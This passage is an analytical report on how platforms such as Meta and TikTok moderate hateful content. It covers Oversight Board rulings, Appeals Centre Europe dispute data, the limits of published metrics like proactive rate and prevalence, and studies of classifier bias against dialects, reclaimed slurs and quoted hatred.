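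In *Gender Identity Debate Videos*, decided the same day, a majority let two posts stay up. One showed a woman confronting a transgender woman in a university bathroom in the United States, with a caption calling the transgender woman a male student "who thinks he's a girl". The other named a transgender girl who had won a school race and described her in similar words. The majority found no direct attack in either post. They reasoned that calling one person male does not deny that transgender people exist, and that neither caption explicitly demanded that anyone be kept out. They also considered access to bathrooms and sports a matter of public debate, and thought the posts unlikely to incite imminent violence or discrimination. A minority read the captions as calls for exclusion and would have removed both posts under the rules in force before January.

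Meta's bullying rule against misgendering private adults applies only if the person targeted reports the post. Meta told the Board that it would have removed the bathroom video under this rule if the woman in it had reported it.

The Board has also ruled in favor of people whose posts Meta removed. One of the 11 posts was a drag artist's video that Meta had removed because it contained a banned slur. The Board treated the removal as an enforcement error because the artist had used the word about themselves, which the rules allow. In another case, the Board overturned Meta's decision about a Kenyan term on its slur list that people often used in political criticism. Within a short period, the Board told Meta that one slur list lacked a word it should contain and that Meta had misjudged a word on another. Both times it advised Meta to consult people in the country about what the words mean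 there.

Juha Tuovinen argued in Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) that the Board was becoming more permissive. In 2021 it had backed the removal of a Dutch family's blackface video because such stereotypes add up and make discrimination more likely. In April 2025 it let Facebook users post South Africa's apartheid-era flag with approving words. It found that the posts broke one of Meta's rules, but allowed them because they did not call for a return to apartheid. Tuovinen acknowledged that the cases differ and that the Board's membership may have changed. The Board's migration decisions, published the same day, also count against his argument, because the majority relied on the accumulation of harm and cited the blackface case. The Board is probably less consistent than Tuovinen suggests, since its members disagree about whether harm has to be imminent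 and the result depends on which members are in the majority.

### The faked councillor, September 2026

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a video, apparently made with AI, that falsely showed a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women", because white people do that too. She and another person reported the video, and both appealed when Meta left it up, but no human reviewed it at either stage. The other person then appealed to the Oversight Board.

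Meta defended its decision as it had in the German case, reading the sentence as a claim about some refugees, not most of them. It also thought the video seemed intended as comedy and did not need a label saying AI had made it. In September 2026 a majority of the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video, holding that it accused refugees as a whole of serious sexual crimes. A minority thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed views and that political speech deserves more room. The absence of "some" from the sentence supports the majority's reading, but the video was meant to discredit the councillor, which supports the minority's.

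Meta's rules did little to protect the councillor herself. Its ban on unwanted manipulated images covers private adults but not adult public figures, and most of the Board thought that, without the hateful sentence, the video should have stayed up with only a "High Risk AI" label.

To address the missing review, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta give AI-generated posts priority when users report them, Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*. That March, after a fabricated war video, the Board had asked Meta for a separate rule on AI content, and Meta declined in May.

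### What Meta did with the recommendations

The April 2025 decisions came with 17 recommendations. In its first response, Meta welcomed the rulings that left up or restored posts and did not mention those that required removals, according to Reuters. Its formal replies followed in June.

In *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle*, Meta accepted one of the four recommendations on migration in full, promising to involve civil society groups earlier when it audits its slur lists. It also began a review of the Polish word. It refused to reverse the presumption about unclear numbers, saying this could force users to explain their positions, an objection the Board's minority also raised. A year later, Meta again based its defence on that presumption in the councillor's case.

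The Board's main request was that Meta study how the January changes affect migrants and LGBTQ people and publish an update every six months. Meta replied that it had assessed the risks before the changes and had taken into account that other rules and user reports would still catch harmful posts. It did not say what risks it had found. At the end of 2025, Meta was still "assessing feasibility".

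Other recommendations have changed how enforcement works. In 2022 the Board found that Meta had wrongly added a Colombian cartoon about police violence to its list of forbidden images, so its software kept removing copies. Meta then set up a team to manage the list and a check that flags entries that match many permitted posts.

Khaled Mansour, writing as co-chair of the Oversight Board in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, said that Meta had implemented 75% of all the Board's recommendations since 2021 in full or in part. The figure may be generous, because the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) described an almost identical share, 74%, as "implementation or progress", which would include work that Meta had only begun. However, the Board requires proof before it counts a recommendation as implemented. Mansour also complained that Meta had been assessing a few recommendations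 for more than two years.

### Appeals Centre Europe

Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Appeals Centre Europe, certified by the Irish media regulator, opened in Dublin in November 2024. It is free for users and covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust and is now funded by fees that the platforms pay for each case, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*.

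The centre's staff judge whether the platform followed its own rules, not whether a post is illegal. The neighbour in Cologne could therefore complain there that the "vermin" post breaks Facebook's rules, but not that it breaks German law. Staff ask the platform for the post and may rule in the user's favour by default if it doesn't arrive within 30 days. If the platform left the post up, they can also view it through the user's link. Decisions took 65 days on average between April 2025 and March 2026, and most people who will ever see a post have seen it by then.

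Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* lists 1,433 cases in which the centre's staff reviewed a post that a platform had left up after someone reported it as hate speech. The staff disagreed with the platform in 70% of these cases.

| Platform | Posts reviewed | Centre disagreed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 291 | 242 | 83% |
| Instagram | 565 | 418 | 74% |
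| Facebook | 385 | 235 | 61% |
| YouTube | 192 | 111 | 58% |
| All four | 1,433 | 1,006 | 70% |

Cases about removed hate speech were much rarer. The centre reviewed 77 and disagreed with the platform in 35 of them (45%). For removals under all rules, it reviewed nearly 600 posts and disagreed with the platform on 52% of them.

Of the centre's roughly 10,300 decisions, 7,378 (72%) were defaults, made without a review. Most of these happened because a platform did not supply the post that had led it to suspend an account. Counting defaults as mistakes would raise the centre's rate of disagreement with platforms from 59% to 88%, but a default does not show that the platform's decision was wrong. It also does little for the suspended user, because the platform does not have to follow it.

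Platforms sometimes comply with the centre's decisions. TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, but the centre found that the post had not degraded anyone from a protected group, and TikTok told the centre that it had carried out the decision. The centre also reviewed more than 1,000 posts that platforms had left up, at the request of three campaign groups from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium. It knows of only a handful of cases in which the platform followed its decision on these posts. In the others, the platforms rejected the decision or did not answer.

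### Why disputed cases say little about all posts

The 70% figure does not mean that platforms wrongly reject 70% of reports. People choose which rejections to dispute, and they mostly choose those they think are wrong. Suppose two platforms each reject 10,000 reports of hateful content:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports wrongly rejected | 500 | 5,000 |
| Reports rightly rejected | 9,500 | 5,000 |
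| Wrong rejections that users dispute | 140 | 140 |
| Right rejections that users dispute | 60 | 60 |
| Share of disputes that users win | 70% | 70% |
| Share of rejections that were wrong | 5% | 50% |

An outside body that saw only the 200 disputes could not tell platform A from platform B. To work out each platform's error rate, it would need to know how much more likely people are to dispute a wrong rejection than a correct one. They are about 44 times as likely on platform A and a little over twice as likely on platform B. Nobody has measured this ratio for real platforms.

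The people who bring disputes are also unusual. The three campaign groups account for over 1,000 reviewed posts, presumably nearly all about hate speech, so they probably supplied most of the 1,433 cases. They know the rules and have reason to send in strong examples. The centre sided with the Slovak group in 84% of its cases and with the Polish group in 64%, a gap about as large as the one between TikTok and YouTube. TikTok's worse result may therefore reflect which groups complained about it, and in which languages, as much as how well it enforces its rules.

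The centre never receives posts that nobody reports or removals that the author accepts. Removal cases are filtered further, because platforms supplied the post in only about a third of them and may find some kinds of post easier to hand over than others. The Oversight Board's cases are even less representative, because the Board looks for hard or important ones.

A single dispute can still prove a particular failure. In March 2026 the non-profit Vigilia Tech sent the centre hundreds of complaints about racist comments on Instagram around a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many of the comments compared black players to monkeys, which Meta's rules plainly forbid. By the time of its report, the centre had reviewed 20 of the complaints and disagreed with Meta about all of them. Several of the comments were still online.

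## What the companies' published figures measure

Appeals Centre Europe and the Oversight Board see only disputed decisions, so they can't work out how often a platform is wrong. The companies have records of every decision and publish some figures. Meta publishes five that matter for hateful content: the number of posts it acted on, the proactive rate, prevalence, the number of posts it restored and, since December 2025, precision. None of the five measures recall, the share of hateful posts that the company catches, though people often mistake one of them for it.

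### Posts acted on

The simplest figure counts the posts, photos, videos and comments that a company removed or covered with a warning. According to Meta's *Content actioned*, removing a Facebook post with four photos counts as five items, one for the post and one for each photo, while removing the same post from Instagram counts as one. If a post breaks several rules, Meta records only one of them, usually the most severe. A post that threatens a religious minority may therefore be counted under violence and incitement rather than hateful conduct.

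Meta's published count of the hateful posts it acts on excludes posts that its software blocks before they appear. It also excludes posts that disappear because Meta closed a whole account or group, unless Meta had judged and acted on them individually. If Meta closes a racist group with 5,000 hateful posts after acting on ten of them, the count goes up by ten.

The number of hateful posts a company removes can rise because its software improves, because users write more of them, or because the company changes what it classes as hate speech. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (2021) put the number removed from Facebook at 31.5 million, up from 25.2 million the quarter before, and attributed the rise to better detection. In 2020 Facebook stopped classing "cruel and insensitive" posts as hate speech and had to revise the figures for three earlier quarters,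 according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*. By early 2025, after Meta loosened its enforcement, the quarterly number had fallen to 3.4 million, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported.

### The proactive rate

The proactive rate is the share of those posts that the company found before any user reported them:

proactive rate = posts found and acted on before a user report ÷ all posts acted on

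*Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020) reports that Facebook's rate for hateful content rose from 23.6% at the end of 2017 to about 95% three years later. The denominator includes only posts that Facebook acted on, so hateful posts that nobody finds don't affect the rate, and the 95% is not the share of all hateful posts that Facebook caught.

Suppose users write 1,000 hateful posts. Software finds and removes 39, and the company removes one more after a user reports it. The proactive rate, the share of removed posts that software found before a user reported them, is 39 ÷ 40, or 97.5%. Recall, the share of all hateful posts that were removed, is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%. If users wrote another 5,000 hateful posts and the company missed all of them, recall would fall below 1% and the proactive rate would still be 97.5%.

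The proactive rate can also rise because a company removes fewer posts. If software finds 40 hateful posts and reviewers confirm another 10 from user reports, the rate is 80%. If reviewers then read fewer reports and confirm only 2, the rate rises to 95% and 8 more hateful posts stay up. Facebook did something like this in 2019, when it cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The *Wall Street Journal*, as reprinted by Slashdot, concluded from internal documents that this had "inflated the apparent success of the technology in its public statistics".

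Meta has changed the definition twice since then. Until late 2022 it counted a post as proactive if software had detected it first, even if a user also reported it before Meta acted. It then began to count such posts as user-reported, which made little difference to the published rates. In 2023 it stopped treating every comment under a reported post as reported, and the rate rose for several rules. The definition is still generous when a user reports a whole Page. According to Meta's *Proactive rate*, any hateful posts Meta then finds on the Page count as proactive unless somebody also reported them individually.

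### The leaked estimate of 2021

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, left the company with a large collection of internal documents and filed at least eight complaints with the American securities regulator, according to CNN (2021). One of the documents estimated the share of hateful content that Facebook acted on. It said "We estimate that we may action as little as 3-5% of hate", as quoted in Shacknews' *Facebook only moderates 3-5% of hateful content*. The estimate for violence and incitement was 0.6%. Facebook's published proactive rate for hateful content in 2021 was over 97%.

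Other estimates inside the company were similar. Gizmodo published a September 2019 post in which an employee cited estimates of about 2% and doubted that the figure would rise much without a major change in strategy. CBS News reported that a researcher who studied Afghanistan estimated that Facebook caught less than 1% of hate speech there.

Journalists compared the leaked figure with Mark Zuckerberg's 2020 testimony to Congress, in which, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), he said Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found. That number is almost certainly the proactive rate, which was about 95% that autumn, so the newspaper's wording changed its meaning. *Facebook Hides Its Hate Speech Problem*, a more careful essay in *Wired*, criticised Haugen's lawyers for claiming that the documents proved Facebook's statements false, since a company can find nearly all of the posts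 it removes without help and still miss nearly all of the hateful posts on its site. The essay still called the real figure dismal, and calculated that Facebook had probably left up about 250 million hateful posts in its groups while removing 12 million. This assumes that Facebook did no better or worse in groups than elsewhere, and that the 3 to 5% refers to posts, though the leaked sentence mentions only "hate" and could refer to views.

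Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, replied for the company in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). He denied that Facebook's technology was inadequate or that the company had misrepresented its progress. He did not dispute the 3 to 5% figure or offer another, and he conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He mainly argued that removals are the wrong measure. Facebook deleted posts only when it was confident, because a lower threshold would penalize people who describe or condemn hateful remarks, and it demoted many of the doubtful posts. He preferred prevalence, the share of content views that are of hate speech, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters to 0.05%.

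The leaked estimate and Facebook's prevalence figure can both be right. If removals prevented only 5% of the views that hateful posts would otherwise have had, prevalence without any removals would have been about 0.053% instead of 0.05%. Removals would then explain very little of the fall that Rosen described, and the rest would have to come from demotion, other changes in what Facebook showed people, or users posting less hateful content. Rosen credited improved AI with a significant part of the fall, which is possible because software also chooses which posts to demote. So the leaked estimate is strong evidence that most hateful posts stayed up, but weaker evidence about how many people saw them.

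### Prevalence

Prevalence measures what people see:

prevalence = views of rule-breaking posts ÷ all views

Facebook (2019) compared measuring prevalence, the share of views that go to hateful posts, to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. A hateful post with 10,000 views counts 10,000 times as much as one with a single view, so a platform can lower its prevalence by stopping a few viral posts early while leaving up thousands that hardly anyone sees.

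Meta can't label every view, so it draws a sample and has reviewers in different regions and languages decide whether the content breaks the rules. It first estimated that 0.10 to 0.11% of views on Facebook from July to September 2020 were of hateful content, or 10 to 11 in every 10,000. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, replied that Facebook's daily users see more than half a trillion posts containing hate speech a year (Abril, 2020, *Facebook’s latest efforts to combat hate speech aren’t enough, ADL says*). The half trillion must be a count of views, so one post seen by a million people counts a million times.

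Because views of hateful content are so rare, the sample has to be very large. If the true prevalence were 0.05%, a random sample of 100,000 views would contain about 50 views of hateful content, and chance could move the estimate to between about 0.036% and 0.064%. Narrowing the range to 0.05–0.06%, the kind Facebook publishes, would take roughly 800,000 labelled views.

A platform can label fewer views if it samples more heavily where it expects to find violations. Engineers at Pinterest describe such a system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives high scores to 10,000 views out of a million. Reviewers label one in ten of these and one in a hundred of the other 990,000.

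| | High-scoring views | All other views |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Labelled | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Found hateful | 40 | 1 |
| Each one represents | 10 views | 100 views |
| Estimated hateful views | 400 | 100 |

The estimate is 500 hateful views per million, or 0.05%, from only 10,900 labels. Its margin of error is a little over half that of a simple random sample of the same size. But a reviewer who misreads one obscure post in the last column can change the estimate by a fifth.

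Labelling mistakes distort the measured prevalence even when the sample is huge. If the true prevalence is 0.05% and reviewers wrongly mark one harmless view in 2,000 as hateful, the measured figure doubles to about 0.1%. Meta has seen similar effects under other rules. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work, so users may have seen no more nudity than before.

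In March 2026 Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that later reports would reflect this. AI can label far more views than people can, which would reduce the error due to chance. Pinterest's engineers also label with an LLM, but they warn that its judgements can drift when the model, the content or the policy changes, and they recommend continual checks against human labels. Meta has a further difficulty because it also uses LLMs to enforce its rules. A model that misses the use of a juice box emoji to mean Jews will leave an antisemitic post up, and a similar model will then label that post harmless in the sample. Measured prevalence would be low because both models had the same gap. Meta's announcement didn't explain whether the same models do both jobs.

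Prevalence also depends on the company's rule at the time. In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported a rise in abuse of American lawmakers after Meta loosened its moderation. A Meta spokesman answered that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). But Meta had narrowed its rule on hateful conduct in January 2025, so comparing early with late 2025 misses the effect of that change, and comparing 2025 with 2024 mixes two definitions.

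Prevalence is an average over all users. A figure of 0.05% could mean that one in every 2,000 posts each user sees is hateful, or that most users see no hateful posts while members of an attacked minority see them every day.

### Restored posts and the EU figures

Restored posts are those that a company removed and later put back. Meta's *Restored content* warns against treating their number as a count of mistakes. When one appeal succeeds, Meta may also restore copies of the post whose removal nobody appealed. It also restores posts that were reasonable to remove at the time, such as those with a malicious link that has since become safe. The count leaves out mistakes that nobody notices or appeals.

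The Digital Services Act requires reports that give more detail about hateful content in the EU. The table covers January to June 2025.

| Hateful conduct, EU | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 923,388 | 1,443,511 |
| Of these, removed by automated means | 453,083 (49%) | 1,282,382 (89%) |
| Complaints about removals | 197,216 | 217,371 |
| Posts restored after a complaint | 22,804 | 34,975 |
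| Restored, as a share of complaints | 12% | 16% |
| Restored, as a share of removals | 2.5% | 2.4% |

The rows don't cover exactly the same posts. A January complaint may concern a post that Meta removed in December, and Meta may restore a post months after the complaint, so the percentages are approximate. Instagram relied on software far more than Facebook did, yet the two platforms restored almost the same share of removed posts. This doesn't prove that software was as accurate as people, because most removals on both platforms drew no complaint.

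Complaints about removals for hateful conduct succeed less often than complaints about other removals. Across all its rules, Meta restored a post for about 35% of the complaints on Facebook. Either its removals for hateful conduct are more accurate than most, or more of the people who complain about them are disputing the rule itself, or the second review repeats the first one's reading of an ambiguous sentence. The published totals aren't enough to tell which.

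The figures for posts wrongly left up cover all rules together, not hateful content alone. EU users complained 1.94 million times about Facebook posts that Meta had left up after a report, and Meta removed 190,252 posts as a result, about one for every ten complaints.

The Act also requires indicators of how accurate the software is. Meta uses the automation overturn rate, the share of automated removals that it later reversed. For Facebook posts in the EU's official languages, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. Meta reports Instagram's figures separately.

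| Automated removals later reversed | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| French | 15.7% | 9.4% |
| German | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| Italian | 23.1% | 6.6% |
| Danish | 16.2% | 22.1% |

Italian has one of the lowest rates on Instagram, which suggests that Meta's software doesn't simply work poorly in Italian. The rates cover every rule, from spam to nudity, so the mix of posts in each language may matter more than how well the software handles the language. For nudity, the number of Facebook posts Meta restored was about 7.6% of the number it removed, three times the share for hateful conduct. A single faulty entry on a matching list could also cause thousands of reversals in one language.

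Meta's overall rate for the two platforms is 4.1%, lower than the rate for any single language on either. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the 4.1% must include a lot that the language figures leave out. Closed accounts are likely part of this, since Meta closed over 100 million of them on Facebook in the EU in those six months and reopened fewer than 1%.

### Enforcement precision

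Outside advisers asked Facebook in 2019 to publish how accurate its enforcement was, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). Meta did so in December 2025 with a new figure called enforcement precision, its estimate of the share of removed content that had broken a rule.

To estimate precision, Meta has people relabel a sample of the posts it acted on. Two people may judge the same post, with a third to settle disagreements, according to Meta's *Precision*. This is a better measure than restorations because it doesn't depend on anyone appealing. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. In December 2024, Meta had estimated that one or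 two of every ten removals might be mistakes, which would be a precision of 80 to 90%. If Meta measured the 2024 and 2026 figures in the same way, precision on Facebook could have improved by one to eleven percentage points.

Sampling also found more mistakes than appeals do. If reversals were the only errors, the software's removals in the EU would have been right about 96% of the time. In samples from later that year, about one removal in ten was wrong. The samples cover the whole world and include human decisions, so the two rates aren't exactly comparable, but one would expect sampling to find more errors when most people don't appeal.

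Meta doesn't publish precision for each rule. On Facebook in the EU, hateful conduct made up about 4% of removals in the first half of 2025, while spam made up 46%. If only half of the removals for hateful conduct were correct, but about 93% of all the others were, overall precision would still be 91%. The published overall figure is therefore compatible with very good or very bad decisions about hateful content.

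In its 2025 report, Meta also stressed that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the posts people made. People made hundreds of billions of posts, nearly all of them harmless, so the percentage would be tiny even if half the removals were wrong. Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes. This objection applies fully to the 0.1% figure but less directly to precision, the share of removals that were correct, although a company that raises its threshold for removal usually raises its precision too. Meta publishes nothing on recall for comparison.

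### TikTok, YouTube and X

TikTok's figures are even higher. In one quarter of early 2026 it removed 184 million videos worldwide, 97% of them through automated detection, and reported a proactive rate of 99.3%, according to IT-Online. It later reinstated 8.8 million, or 4.8%. TikTok (2026) cited a similar reinstatement rate, under 5% for the last quarter of 2025, as evidence of accuracy when a human rights organisation asked about its moderation.

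YouTube's figures from spring 2020 are a good reason to doubt that reading. While most of its reviewers were at home, half of all appeals succeeded, but restored videos made up only 1.4% of removals. YouTube's accuracy that quarter would have been 98.6% by TikTok's measure.

According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok reported removing about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025. TikTok also reported that software made 93.8% of the decisions alone, and that 97.6% of these automated decisions proved correct on later checks. If those checks are mostly appeals, the 97.6% has the same weakness as the reinstatement figure, but if TikTok checked a random sample, it measures something closer to Meta's precision. The total includes comments for the first time, so it can't be compared with earlier totals.

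YouTube's version of prevalence, the violative view rate, covers all of its rules together. X is harder to compare with the other companies because it often hides hateful posts instead of deleting them. Counting only deletions leaves out much of X's enforcement, but including hidden posts combines two very different penalties.

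## Permitted posts removed by mistake

In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes, but the estimate covered all its rules, not just those on hateful content. Outside researchers can't see most removed posts, so some have tested classifiers to find which kinds of harmless posts they mistake for hateful ones. Others have collected removals that users complained about, many of them involving posts about Israel and the Palestinians. Meta had often made those removals under a rule other than the ones on hateful content, such as its rule against praising terrorist organisations.

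### Words that name a group

People who attack a group usually name it, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear mostly in attacks in the comments used to train a classifier. The classifier then treats the words themselves as a sign of abuse. For example, suppose a tenth of all the training comments are toxic, but 600 of the 1,000 that contain "gay" are. A classifier that relied only on that word would give every comment containing it a toxicity score of 0.6, including harmless ones.

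An early version of Google's Perspective tool gave high toxicity scores to innocuous sentences such as "I am a gay man", according to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019). Slides by Jigsaw, published by Data Council, show that the tool gave 0.82 to an announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival was starting that day and 0.46 to a plain definition of the word "Muslim".

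Jigsaw corrected the fault by adding harmless text that used the same words. It took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, assumed that they were not toxic, and added them to its existing 127,820 examples, an increase of less than 4%. In the invented collection, adding 1,000 harmless comments containing "gay" would halve the score to 0.3. Engineers can make this correction only for words they have thought of.

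### African American English

Many black Americans speak and write African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Some of its everyday words sound rude to outsiders. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in the dialect, 95%.

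The researchers then trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. A separate program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The table shows how often each classifier gave tweets a label that people had not given them.

| Wrongly given label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (smaller collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
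| "Hate" (smaller collection) | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| "Abusive" (larger collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| "Hateful" (larger collection) | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The large gaps are in the "offensive" and "abusive" classes, and platforms' rules on hateful content allow much of the content in them. In the smaller collection, white-aligned tweets were wrongly labeled "hate" more often. A platform that removed only what these classifiers called hateful would therefore have treated the two groups much less unequally than the 46% figure suggests.

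Davidson and colleagues did find a gap between groups in how often classifiers labelled tweets as hate when they tested ordinary tweets instead of labelled collections. They trained classifiers on five collections and ran them on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in language associated with black Americans, and from 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in language associated with white Americans. The classifier trained on the smaller collection from the other study, which Davidson had helped to compile, labelled 4.9% of the first group's tweets as hate and 1.9% of the second's. The one trained on the larger collection labelled 11.1% and 6.1%.

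Nobody had checked these tweets by hand, so Davidson and colleagues couldn't tell which flags were wrong. They argue that white-aligned tweets should, if anything, contain more racist abuse, because black Americans are so often its targets. Part of the gap in flagging comes from one word derived from a slur, which appeared in 2.25% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. When the researchers compared only tweets containing the same keyword, the gap narrowed in most cases but did not disappear.

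The bias begins with the people who label the tweets. Sap and colleagues asked paid workers, three quarters of whom described themselves as white, whether a tweet could be offensive to anyone. When the workers saw only the text, they said yes for 42.5% of the African American English tweets. When they had instructions to consider the author's likely race, they said yes for 30.1%. Some of them may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, but a classifier trained on the second set of labels would still flag fewer of these tweets.

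Engineers can also change how they train the classifier. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), used adversarial training, in which a second model tries to guess a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal numbers, and training rewards the classifier when those guesses fail. This leaves the classifier less able to treat dialect as a sign of abuse. It flagged far fewer harmless tweets in African American English and detected hate speech almost as well as before.

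### Reclaimed slurs and quoted hatred

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* to find out which kinds of post a classifier gets wrong, which an overall accuracy score doesn't show. They interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, and asked what moderation systems get wrong. Several complained that software flags people who quote a hateful remark to criticise it.

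The researchers used the answers and earlier studies to create 29 tests, 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones that resemble them. For example, one test includes "I hate immigrants" and another includes "I love immigrants". Most sentences come from templates with a gap for the group's name, so each of seven groups gets the same number. Five trained people labelled every sentence, and the researchers threw out any template that produced a disputed one. That left 3,728 short sentences with almost undisputed labels.

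They ran the tests on four systems in late 2020 and early 2021. Two were versions of Google's BERT model, trained on the same two collections that Sap and colleagues used. The others were Perspective's identity attack score, with a threshold of 0.5, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. The table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged as hateful.

| Sentences | BERT (smaller collection) | BERT (larger collection) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
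|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| Hateful uses of slurs | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| *Harmless sentences:* | | | | |
| Reclaimed slurs | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| Condemnation that quotes the insult | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
| Denials, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 79.4% | 41.3% | 15.9% | 0% |
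| Praise of a group | 78.3% | 47.1% | 46.0% | 0% |

All four systems flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. The exact difference means little, because the two sets contain slightly different slurs and the reclaimed set has only 81 sentences. But no threshold on such a system would remove the insults and leave the reclaimed uses alone. Perspective flagged every reclaimed use of a slur for black people and of two slurs for gay men, so it would have penalised members of the groups that the rule protects.

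The systems also wrongly flagged posts that quoted hateful remarks to condemn them. If the neighbour in Cologne copied the "vermin" sentence and added that such remarks are deeply hurtful, most of her post would consist of the insult. Three of the systems flagged between two thirds and five sixths of sentences like hers. SiftNinja did better only because it flagged hardly anything, and it missed 91% of the hateful sentences. Perspective rarely flagged neutral mentions of a group, which fits the repair that Jigsaw had made, but it still flagged almost half of the sentences that praised a group.

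HateCheck's sentences average about nine words, and none of the systems tested belonged to a large social media platform. A company that removed only posts scoring above 0.9 would also make fewer of these errors than the table shows, and miss more hateful posts. The figures show what kinds of text software of that period tended to misclassify, but they don't measure how many permitted posts companies removed.

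*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. It left out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent, but it still covers condemnation of hate speech, which is easier to translate.

### Tests of newer models

More recent software still had these faults. Tonneau and colleagues used their labelled tweets to test the best public classifiers for each language and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that was one of the strongest of its time. They gave GPT-5.1 no examples to learn from. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but only by flagging many more permitted ones. Stronger models have appeared since, and a detailed written rule might also have helped.

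As in the earlier HateDay study, the classifiers' most common error was to flag rude tweets as hateful, and they also flagged tweets that quoted or mentioned hatred. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful.

Most of the systems in Chance and Chang's 2026 test still misclassified reclaimed slurs. The evidence on dialect and ethnicity is more encouraging, since Malik and colleagues found in 2025 that cues to a speaker's ethnicity affected larger language models less than smaller ones.

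The people in a conversation often know more than the platform about who is speaking, as Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Take the Power Back*, a study of 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech. Users can often recognise a reclaimed word or a critical quotation that software misclassifies.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

Tests on public models can't show what happens inside a company. The fullest outside review of a deployed system followed the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, when Palestinian users complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts. The Oversight Board asked for an independent assessment of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its report in 2022.

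BSR (2022) interviewed Meta's staff and the people affected, and examined internal data and individual cases. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user and had missed more violations in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking reviewers in the weeks before the fighting. On peak days the number of cases rose as much as tenfold.

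The report traces the Arabic mistakes to several likely causes:

- Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, which is less common than others.
- Reviewers who didn't know the dialect may have judged some of the posts, and the classifiers then learned from their mistaken labels.
- American law on support for terrorist organisations affected Palestinians more than Israelis, because Hamas governed Gaza and Meta's rule made no exception for praising it as a government.

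BSR found no sign that Meta or its staff had intended to favour either side, and described the unequal effects as unintentional bias. The report contains no error rates, and BSR warned that nobody knew how many Arabic and Hebrew posts had broken the rules. Arabic speakers might have posted more violations per head, which would also have led to more wrongful removals, even if the software was equally accurate in both languages.

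Most of the mistakes that BSR describes involved rules other than the one on hateful content, especially those on dangerous organisations and on violence and incitement. In the best-known case, a contractor's employee copied terms from an American government list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and mistakenly added #AlAqsa to Meta's list of blocked hashtags. Instagram then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

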